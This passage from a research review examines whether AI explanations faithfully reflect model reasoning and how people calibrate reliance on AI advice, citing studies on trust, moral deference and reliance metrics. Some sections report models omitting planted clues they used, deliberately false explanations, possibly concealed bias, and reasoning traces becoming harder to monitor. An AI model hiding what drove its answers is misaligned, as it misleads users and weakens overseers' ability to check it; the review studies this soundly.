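The results from Mayne and colleagues count against the strongest version of the first reason, that models have no special access to their own decision-making. If that were true, a model's own explanations should be no more useful than another model's. The Gemma 3 models' own explanations were slightly more useful, and they could not have been summaries of written reasoning, because these models write none before answering. The advantage was only 1.7 points, however, so Herrewijnen and colleagues are right that nobody should treat an explanation as a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

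They also object to many of the tests that researchers use. These tests often change or delete parts of a question and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. But a model's answer can also change because of a missing comma or by chance. A model may also ignore the question and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still label a review as positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses an opinion.

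Mayne and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using realistic cases instead of deleting words, and they got similar results with differently worded prompts. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss prediction as a separate test because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Explanations can be informative across thousands of cases even when any single one is doubtful, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

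Other tests can show what an explanation leaves out, as well as how often explanations are unfaithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this by comparing the ideas in a question that most affect a model's answer with the ideas that the model's explanation mentions.

An older method is to plant a clue to the answer in the question and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. When Anthropic tried this with reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the clues it used 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Explanations that left out the clue were also significantly longer than those that mentioned it, so an explanation can look thorough and still omit what influenced the answer.

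Those models are now old, and Mayne and colleagues argue that newer ones use planted clues less often. If so, the test reveals little about newer models, because it can detect concealment only when a model has used the clue. Reading reasoning traces may also become less useful as models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, a trend the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

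### How people rate false explanations

*Walk the Talk?* warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make people overconfident in a model's decisions. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, tested whether people trust such explanations less than ordinary ones. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI assistant. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the suggestions. Some had an ordinary explanation, while others had one that the researchers had told the model to make false.

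Participants first rated each response separately, from 1 to 5, on whether it made sense, whether it helped and whether they trusted the assistant. None of these ratings differed significantly between the types of response. Average ratings were close to 4, so people seem to have trusted almost everything they saw.

The participants then ranked the responses by trustworthiness, and the differences were clear. They ranked ordinary explanations above deliberately false ones, and false explanations above responses that gave no reasons and only claimed that the assistant had thought carefully.

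Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may recognise misleading replies when they can compare them, but are poor at catching deception in a single reply. The first part is doubtful, because a model that has to invent a false reason may write an odd one, and people could mark it down for that without realising that it was unfaithful. The instructions may also have changed the headlines, so some participants may have ranked the replies by which headline was better.

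It is also unclear how faithful the ordinary explanations were. Sharma and colleagues assumed that these explanations reflected the models' real reasoning, and they acknowledge this as a key limitation. If many were unfaithful too, the experiment compared ordinary explanations with deliberately bad ones rather than faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

The ratings of single responses are more relevant to everyday use, because chatbots usually show one reply at a time. But these ratings measure only what people said about trust. Participants lost nothing by choosing a bad headline, and the experiment did not record whether they relied on the suggestions.

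Comparing Sonnet 4.5's answers to two similar questions exposed the problem in the income example. Comparing several explanations probably would not have, because the model's explanation was sensible and a more faithful one that mentioned race might well have looked worse. A parent could test advice about a promotion the same way, by asking again with "father" in place of "mother". They would need to ask each version several times, since a single change of answer could be chance.

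### Does it matter if the answer is right?

There is a good argument that faithfulness is irrelevant to someone who only needs one correct answer. If a chatbot produces a valid proof, the theorem is true however the chatbot came up with it. The same is true of a valid path through Fok and Weld's maze.

Herrewijnen and colleagues apply similar thinking to less certain decisions. They suggest that people treat explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as reports of how a model reasoned. In their medical example, which resembles Miller's evaluative AI, the model presents evidence and the doctor chooses the diagnosis. The doctor can judge whether a symptom supports a diagnosis without knowing whether it influenced the model.

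Even an unfaithful explanation may contain signs that the answer is wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1's labels for more than 100,000 short texts, such as film reviews and news stories. A simpler program identified words in each text that counted for or against a label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations of wrong labels mentioned more of the words that counted against the label. But the paper describes counting words for or against the simpler program's label, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. If so, the result may largely mean that DeepSeek-R1 cited words that supported its own wrong label, which would be less useful as a warning.

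The argument from proofs is weaker when the reasons don't settle the question and a doctor relies on the model to judge how much each one matters. In the earlier heart patient example, the explanation cited chest pain and an ECG, but age had tipped the model's answer. If someone had entered the wrong age, a faithful explanation could have alerted a doctor who knew the patient's real age.

Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems to conflict with their advice to treat explanations as arguments, but the two positions are compatible if the advice applies only to arguments that people can check for themselves. When people have to trust the model's judgment, the real basis for that judgment matters even for a single answer.

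Faithfulness matters more when people will use the system again. A manager who reads that short service made the saleswoman likely to resign will expect the software to rate long-serving staff as less likely to resign. If the prediction was actually based on pay and education, the manager will misjudge when to rely on the software.

Unfaithful explanations can also hide discrimination. If an explanation mentions only occupation and education, an employer has no reason to ask whether race changed the result. Mayne and colleagues looked for this pattern in the income task. Highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not when race, sex or age did. This suggests that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant information. It is some evidence against systematic concealment, but it doesn't rule out bias in a particular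 decision or show whether the decisions themselves were fair.

A false explanation of a decision can cause someone to waste their appeal against it. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again and is rejected again, because the decision did not depend on income. They also miss the chance to challenge the use of their postcode.

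### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith with other contributors, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It includes honesty among its core requirements and rules out manipulation. It treats it as a warning sign if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. This test applies well to explanations. A chatbot that recommended a product to earn a commission, but mentioned only its good reviews, would fail it.

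The constitution accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI advice they cannot easily check, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. It asks Claude to help create conditions in which people's trust in AI depends on whether it is deserved. Explanations that conceal the real basis of a recommendation would undermine this, because people would judge the system on false information.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Being truthful about what it does would presumably rule out inventing reasons for a recommendation. Another value, supporting human agency, involves strengthening people's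 ability to understand and choose for themselves.

A model could try to meet these honesty standards and still give unfaithful explanations, because it may lack the information to report its reasoning accurately. People, too, can misremember why they made a choice. Developers therefore need to test explanations against behaviour as well as tell models to be honest. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no workable tests designed specifically for faithful reasoning.

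Training may make a model's explanations more useful for predicting its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues applied their prediction test to published versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from different stages of its training. The gain from its explanations stayed flat or fell while the model learned from large amounts of text, then rose during the later training that turned it into an assistant. They suggest that developers could reward models directly for explanations that make their behaviour easier to predict.

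## Reasons that conflict with the user's own values

On personal and moral questions, a user may accept an AI's recommendation but reject its reasons, or the reverse. Because these questions have no correct answers, researchers have measured which advisers people choose and how much advice changes people's judgments.

### Three advisers built from one person's values

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues recruited 121 people in the US and UK, 45% of whom asked chatbots about personal decisions at least a few times a week. Participants first completed a 21-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each item described a person, and participants rated how similar that person was to them from 1 to 6.

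Participants then read eight dilemmas, each between two opposing values. Four set achievement against either fairness to everyone or loyalty to people close to you, and four set independence against either security or meeting other people's expectations. The researchers assumed that each participant would favour the option that matched whichever of the two values they had scored higher on.

One dilemma is about a birthday party. The user's best friend, Maya, is anxious about her 30th birthday party, which she has planned for months. The user is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday. Suppose a participant averages 5.5 on the items about loyalty to close friends and family, and 3.5 on those about achievement. The researchers would infer that this person favours going to the party, and the three advisers would reply like this:

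| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in both | Go to the party | Maya has always supported you, and being there shows that you care |
| Matches in decision only | Go to the party | Handling a busy schedule with composure builds your reputation |
| Matches in reasons only | Stay home and prepare | You are too drained to be warm company, and the friendship needs attention you can really give |

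Someone who put achievement first would see different advice. The adviser that matched both their choice and their reasons would tell them to stay home because the presentation is a test of their competence. The adviser that matched only their reasons would tell them to go to the party for the sake of their reputation.

After each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. The adviser that matched only their reasons was chosen 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their reasons and their decision and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. Its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear a case for the other option, provided it appeals to something they care about.

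### Were people choosing the reasons or the decision?

The 40% figure is weaker evidence for shared reasons than it looks, because two of the three advisers always recommended the same option. Suppose people care only about the decision, and 60% of the time they want the option that their measured values favour. The two advisers that recommend this option would each get about 30% of selections, and the third would get the remaining 40%. These shares, which assume that reasons play no part, almost match the real ones.

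A fourth adviser, with the opposite decision and the opposite reasons, would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers wrote its replies but did not show them to participants. Only two advisers gave the same decision, one with matching reasons and one with opposing reasons, and the 1.9-point difference between them was not significant. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not reflect a general preference for matching reasons.

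That comparison may also have been too weak to reveal a preference for shared reasons. In a check before the main study, 42 other people correctly identified the value behind 94% of individual replies. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5. Participants may not have noticed that one adviser recommended going to the party for Maya's sake and another recommended it for the sake of their reputation.

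The researchers also inferred what participants would do from the questionnaire instead of asking them. Someone who values loyalty to friends might still want to stay home. The adviser meant to disagree with that person would then have recommended what they already wanted and given a caring reason for it.

The sample makes this more likely. On the questionnaire, 88% of participants put fairness and care for others above achievement and power. So in the four dilemmas about achievement, most participants saw the reasons-only adviser use caring or fair-minded reasons to support the more self-interested option, such as charging a friend for a performance or taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. In an exploratory analysis, participants preferred this adviser more strongly in these dilemmas than in the other four.

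Participants' explanations also suggest that the questionnaire did not fully capture their views. Of the 95 explanations analysed, 31 mentioned that the chosen adviser matched the person's thinking, values or choices. These 31 people had chosen the three advisers in almost equal numbers: 9 chose the one that matched both their decision and their reasons, 12 the one that matched their decision, and 10 the one that matched their reasons.

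Other evidence also suggests that agreement with the decision matters. In the earlier experiment on AI moral verdicts, Park, Deng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between trust and agreement with the verdict. Participants in that experiment rated a single verdict rather than choosing between advisers.

The dilemmas were also unusual. Each value had to clearly favour a different option, and GPT-5.5 found such a conflict in only 57 of the 200 everyday dilemmas the researchers started with. Most of the others involved more similar values, such as caring for one person and keeping a family secure.

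### From asking for advice to letting the AI act

In the last part of the study, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. For six tasks, such as apologising to a friend or choosing which job candidates should advance, they decided which adviser they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also chose whether to let an adviser draft replies to five friends who wanted advice. This time, they could refuse all three advisers.

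The middle columns of this table show how the selections were divided when people did choose an adviser:

| | Matches in both | Decision only | Reasons only | Refused all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the original dilemmas | 31% | 29% | 40% | Not an option |
| Consulting, personal messages | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| Consulting, decisions about others | 34% | 30% | 36% | 13% |
| Drafting advice to friends | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
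| Acting, personal messages | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Acting, decisions about others | 32% | 34% | 34% | 40% |

The preference for the reasons-only adviser disappeared. Compared with the original dilemmas, selections shifted by 12.9 points from this adviser to the one that matched in both, a significant change. But no adviser had a significant lead in any of the new roles. When people chose which adviser to allow to act, each received about a third of the selections, as expected from random choice.

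Park and colleagues interpret the change as a shift towards advisers that share the user's decisions. People may care more about the decision when they can't overrule it. But the two parts of the study differed in more than the adviser's autonomy. The tasks were new, and participants could not see what any adviser would recommend. They had only a colour-coded name, a recap and their memory of eight earlier replies to go on, so they may have had little basis for a preference.

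The rise in refusals is clearer. Overall, people refused every adviser in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The consulting and acting figures come from the same people and the same six tasks, so different tasks cannot explain the gap. However, both questions appeared on the same screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently, and the choices were hypothetical.

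People whose competing values differed more in strength were more likely to refuse help. The third of participants with the smallest differences refused help in 5% of choices about consulting, compared with 17% for the third with the largest. For drafting, the figures were 16% and 41%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that matching a chatbot to people's values may be least effective at persuading those who hold them most strongly to use it.

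### Advice that changes moral judgments

Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, but not whether they followed its advice. Other experiments have tested whether AI advice changes people's moral judgments, and whether giving reasons makes the advice more persuasive.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave arguments sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on the wording or on chance.

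Participants read one of these answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

The advice influenced people's judgments in both versions, including when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, both groups should have given the same answers, on average, about what they would have thought without it, but each group's answers were skewed towards the advice it had read.

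These results come from the 767 people, out of 1,851 recruited, who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. The effect may have been smaller among people who paid less attention. Every answer included an argument, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the recommendation.

*Justification optional* reports a later experiment by Krügel and colleagues with 1,269 people. Participants were no more likely to accept advice when it came with an ethical justification, whether they believed the adviser was a chatbot or a human. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind offers people an easy way out of a dilemma.

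### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants everyday moral dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds that they could get $300 online. Participants answered on a scale from −50 (take the higher price) to 50 (keep the promise), before and after reading advice from an AI.

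The experiment on reasons had 663 participants, and the AI always recommended the more selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for it, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group read a neutral summary of the dilemma after the recommendation. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

People moved 6.9 points towards the recommendation when it came without reasons, and 6.9 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. Based on the published averages, they moved about 10 points towards it when the reasons were sensible, which was not significantly more than when there were no reasons.

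Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the AI as long as its advice seemed good enough. By deference, they mean changing your mind because of who or what made the recommendation, rather than because you weighed the reasons yourself. Deferring to a better-informed adviser is often sensible on factual questions, but many philosophers are more worried about moral deference. Someone who relies only on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong has not understood why it might be wrong, and may be less able to work out what to do in other cases.

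The results fit this interpretation, but the reasons may also have added little because participants did not share them. Before reading any advice, people leaned towards keeping the promise, with an average of about 25. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 189 people rated the quality of selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and that of altruistic advice at 79. People who care about keeping their word may not have found the extra money a good reason to break it. If so, the experiment is better evidence about reasons that conflict with people's values than about reasons in general.

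Even then, people moved towards a recommendation whose reasons many of them probably disliked. This is the closest these experiments come to testing directly whether people accept advice while rejecting its reasons, though the researchers did not measure each person's values.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, that reasons do persuade. In the experiment, 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, some alone and others after hearing from a group of people or from what they believed was an AI. In 12 of the dilemmas, the advice deliberately went against what most people would choose. Participants conformed significantly more when the AI added a sentence or two of philosophical justification than when it gave only an answer, a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations.

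Participants had to answer aloud straight after the AI spoke, which may have put more pressure on them than reading advice on a screen. But the paper's description of its measure is confusing. It treats answers close to a set of "predicted" responses as conformity, yet it also says these predictions came from people who had received no advice. If so, closer answers would mean the AI had less influence. Until the researchers clear this up, their result is weak evidence against the findings of the two larger experiments.

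### Influence without trust

People can be influenced on moral questions by an adviser they say they don't trust. In another experiment, Landes and colleagues had 490 people chat with an AI that gave some of them useful answers and others useless ones, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. The AI then gave everyone the same sensible-sounding advice on a moral dilemma. People who had received useless answers trusted the AI much less, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how far the advice changed their judgments.

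People may also follow advice that opposes their own first choice. In experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff had people make a decision, read advice from an AI or a human, and decide again. People often changed their decision when the advice opposed it, particularly in everyday dilemmas, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change. Wolff recorded people's first choices directly, whereas Park and colleagues inferred them from people's values.

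Agreement does not guarantee trust, either. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* describes research in which people who agreed with an AI's moral decision still expected to disagree with it in future. They also trusted human and AI advisers less when the advice followed utilitarian principles, which favour whatever does the most good overall. Those advisers often differed from others in both the actions they recommended and the reasons they gave, so people may have objected to either. Expecting future disagreement is still reasonable, because an adviser that reaches the same conclusion as the user for different reasons may well recommend something else next time.

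## What calibrated trust in AI advice requires

People with calibrated trust follow advice when it is likely to be right and reject it when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers cannot score this on moral dilemmas, which have no agreed correct answer. When a question does have a correct answer, simple arithmetic shows how well people must tell right advice from wrong to do better than they would by always following the AI.

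### Correcting more mistakes than you make

In a yes-or-no choice, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, a person's accuracy is:

accuracy = p × share of right recommendations accepted + (1 − p) × share of wrong recommendations rejected

The reader in the opening section's example received 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Their score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, the same as if they had accepted everything. They corrected eight of the AI's mistakes but made eight of their own by rejecting good advice.

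To beat the AI, a person has to correct more mistakes than they introduce:

(1 − p) × share of wrong recommendations rejected > p × share of right recommendations rejected

An AI that is right 80% of the time gives four right recommendations for every wrong one. The reader therefore has to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, and they were exactly four times as likely (40% compared with 10%). Had they caught 12 of the wrong recommendations instead of 8, they would have scored 84%. The requirement rises steeply as the AI improves:

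| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier a person must be to reject wrong advice than right advice |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

With a 95% accurate AI, someone who rejected 10% of the right recommendations could not beat it even by catching every mistake.

People in experiments are often much less selective than they need to be about which advice they reject. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right 75% of the time, so people had to be more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Those who saw explanations were only about 1.5 times as likely, rejecting 37.7% of the wrong recommendations and 25.4% of the right ones.

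An acceptance rate close to the AI's accuracy does not prove good judgment, as the example in the opening section showed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who accepts 70% of its recommendations at random will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If they accepted every recommendation, they would be right 70% of the time.

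Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. Suppose people accept half of this AI's recommendations at random, which makes their decisions right 50% of the time. One explanation leads them to accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another leads them to accept 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct recommendations. People's accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but only the explanation that made them more selective improved their judgment.

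### Measuring what the advice changed

These formulas count it as over-reliance whenever a person accepts a wrong recommendation, even if they would have made the same mistake alone. The two measures used in Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment leave such cases out. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed these measures and call the rate of taking right advice "relative AI reliance" and the rate of resisting wrong advice "relative self-reliance".

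Suppose the reader of the 100 recommendations had written down their own answers beforehand, with these results:

| | Reader right at first | Reader wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | 60, kept all 60 | 20, switched on 12 |
| AI wrong (20) | 10, kept 8 | 10, kept all 10 |

Their relative AI reliance is 12 / 20 = 60%, and their relative self-reliance is 8 / 10 = 80%. The advice raised their score from 70 to 80, because it led them to correct 12 wrong answers and change 2 right answers to wrong ones. They accepted 12 wrong recommendations, but 10 of those only confirmed a mistake they had already made.

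Reporting the two measures separately can also reveal a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. But people who saw examples were worse at keeping their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. The study could not establish whether examples did more good than harm.

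Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies in their review used this approach. A practical drawback is that researchers have to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. In everyday use, many people never form an independent answer, and making them do so may change how they respond.

Guo and colleagues instead use decision theory to define two reference points. The baseline is the score from always trusting one's own answer or always trusting the AI's, whichever is better. The benchmark is the best score a perfectly rational person could expect by choosing between the two answers in each case.

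They then divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases:

reliance loss = benchmark − best possible score at the person's actual reliance level

discrimination loss = best possible score at that level − the person's actual score

Guo and colleagues express both as shares of the gap between baseline and benchmark.

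The reader disagreed with the AI 30 times and followed it in 14 of those cases. Always following the AI would have given a score of 80, the baseline. Choosing correctly in all 30 disagreements would have meant following the AI 20 times, for a score of 90. By following it only 14 times, the reader could have scored at most 84. They scored 80, so they lost 6 points by following the AI too rarely and 4 by following it in the wrong cases.

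By this measure the reader under-relied on the AI, even though the simple count showed more cases of over-reliance (12) than under-reliance (8). Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition produces this kind of contradiction. Researchers who see only the 12 accepted mistakes might try to make the reader more sceptical, which could make things worse.

The benchmark in this example is too generous because it assumes that someone could settle every disagreement correctly. Guo and colleagues rely on hindsight in a similar way for their main estimates, but they report that a more cautious method supports the same conclusions.

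They applied the framework to the law-school logic questions used by Bansal and colleagues, who had blamed over-reliance when explanations failed to improve decisions. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it in the wrong cases, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. Making people generally more or less trusting would therefore have helped little.

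### Good decisions with bad results

Following advice can also be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details. An AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one of them does. If only the result counts, the bank was right to follow the advice on one application and wrong to follow it on the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

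Fok and Weld use the term outcome-graded reliance for judging a person's decision to follow an AI by whether its advice turned out to be right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate when the person should expect it to do better than they would. If the AI is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong.

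Their other objection is that outcome grading ignores what people do after they reject advice. Suppose Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise work alone:

Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

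Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, yet Blake is wrong nearly half the time. With so many options, Blake can recognise a wrong answer and still not find the right one.

Strategy grading is closer to what calibrated trust means, but it is harder to apply because researchers have to estimate what a person should have expected, given what that person knew. People can use an AI's overall record to decide whether to follow it in general, but a policy based only on that record can't beat the better of the person and the AI working alone. To do so, people need to know when the AI is unreliable. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who usually trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow.

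### Reasons that people can check

An explanation could provide this case-by-case information, but Guo and colleagues point out that one derived only from the case and the AI's recommendation gives a perfectly rational person nothing new, because they already have both. It can still help real people by saving them work. An explanation that quotes a document they have not seen does add information.

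Fok and Weld think explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, as a highlighted path through a maze does. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction about reoffending doesn't let people do this, because nobody can use it to check whether the person will reoffend.

Small changes to the question can make an AI's answer uncheckable. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to the recommended exit is not much use without paths to the other two.

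Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five of these tasks, and in all five, people with AI help outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people also outperformed both when they received only recommendations and confidence scores.

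The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified published studies whose results were already known. For example, they class the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with logic questions as uncheckable, yet Cohen and colleagues' students beat the AI on the same kind of question when they saw ChatGPT-5's explanations. Perhaps the newer explanations were easier to check. Fok and Weld do say that verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on the explanation, the task and the person. But if any success can count as evidence that the answer was checkable, the theory is hard to refute. In a better test, independent judges would rate how easy the explanations are to check before anyone measures decisions.

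People also have to use the opportunity. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study did not, even when an explanation contradicted the answer, as in the Brazil example.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that many earlier explanations took about as much effort to check as the original task. For instance, checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer may take nearly as much effort as reading the passage.

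In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In one experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or its answer with a highlighted path. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no effect in the 10-square mazes but had expected one in the 25-square mazes. The result supports the idea that explanations help more when the task is hard, but the theory did not correctly predict how hard the task had to be.

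Their other experiments also fit the theory. Over-reliance fell further when explanations were easier to check, and it also fell when people could earn more for correct answers. People put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to understand.

Errors are unusually easy to spot in a maze, because anyone can see when a path goes through a wall. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, a bonus for accuracy did not stop wrong AI verdicts from misleading people. This may still be consistent with the theory, because someone who wants the bonus and thinks the AI is more accurate than they are has a good reason to follow it.

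Effort may also help explain why most participants in Warren and colleagues' study read the documents on their screen, while most in Kim and colleagues' study ignored the links. But even people who opened a link usually followed the wrong answers, so making sources easier to reach would solve only part of the problem.

The cost-benefit argument can be turned into a rough formula:

value of checking = chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals this × cost of the mistake

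Suppose a mistake would cost £200 and a check would catch 80% of mistakes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £200 = £8. If it is wrong 1% of the time, checking is worth £1.60. People therefore have good reason to check less as AI improves, provided they are the ones harmed by the mistakes. When the mistakes harm a patient or a loan applicant instead, the person using the AI may check less than they should.

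### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to make people think is to ask for their own answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, this and other "cognitive forcing" methods, such as delaying the advice, reduced over-reliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that these methods also made people follow correct advice less often.

A larger recent experiment, reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect on over-reliance. In it, 300 people judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was right about 11 of them. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the others gave their own answer, saw the prediction and then answered again. Some people in each half also saw the three facts about the student that best fitted the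 prediction.

People who decided first were significantly more likely to accept wrong advice, with odds about 1.6 times as high in the paper's statistical model. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into the question were more open to the AI's suggestion. But everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the effect might not hold for other mistakes.

Participants' final answers were 73% accurate on average, the same as the AI's. Those who decided first had scored 67% on their initial answers, so they probably gained from the advice, but there is no sign that people's judgment made the final answers more accurate than the advice alone.

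The experiment also shows why a trust questionnaire can't replace a measure of behaviour. Reported trust correlated with agreement at only 0.25, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation between people. In Sun's fact-checking experiment, a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on the AI had a higher correlation of 0.425, but that still accounts for only 18% of the variation. Explanations also raised trust among people who decided first and slightly lowered it among those who did not, so an explanation that builds trust in one setup may not do so in another.

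### Adapting explanations to trust

Another approach is to adjust the help people get according to whether they trust the AI too little or too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

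These ratings predicted what people did next. In cases where the doctor and the AI had initially disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. This link between trust and behavior is much stronger than in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because people here rated their trust just before each decision instead of once at the end.

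The adaptive version of the AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons why that answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In separate tests of the two methods, supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when trust was high. Both methods also improved accuracy at those times.

A further test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group:

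| | No adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always giving doctors reasons that supported the AI's advice made their decisions worse. Making people wait 10 seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

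These results are promising, but each group had only 20 doctors. The supporting reasons also came with a 15-second wait, so the extra time may have contributed to their effect. Because the help itself could change people's trust, the moments of low or high trust may not have been comparable between the groups.

Using this method outside an experiment would be harder. The AI needs an estimate of how much the person trusts it, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer this from people's earlier decisions. The thresholds also don't depend on how accurate the AI is. A trust rating of 9 out of 10 is reasonable for an AI that is nearly always right, and arguments against its answers could then do harm. Software that gives sceptical people only the reasons in its favour also risks manipulating them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

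### Less over-reliance at the price of more under-reliance

Several methods reduce over-reliance mainly by making people accept less advice, whether it is correct or incorrect. Examples are the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, the three-paragraph display in Irons and colleagues' experiment, and the forcing methods in the 2021 experiment.

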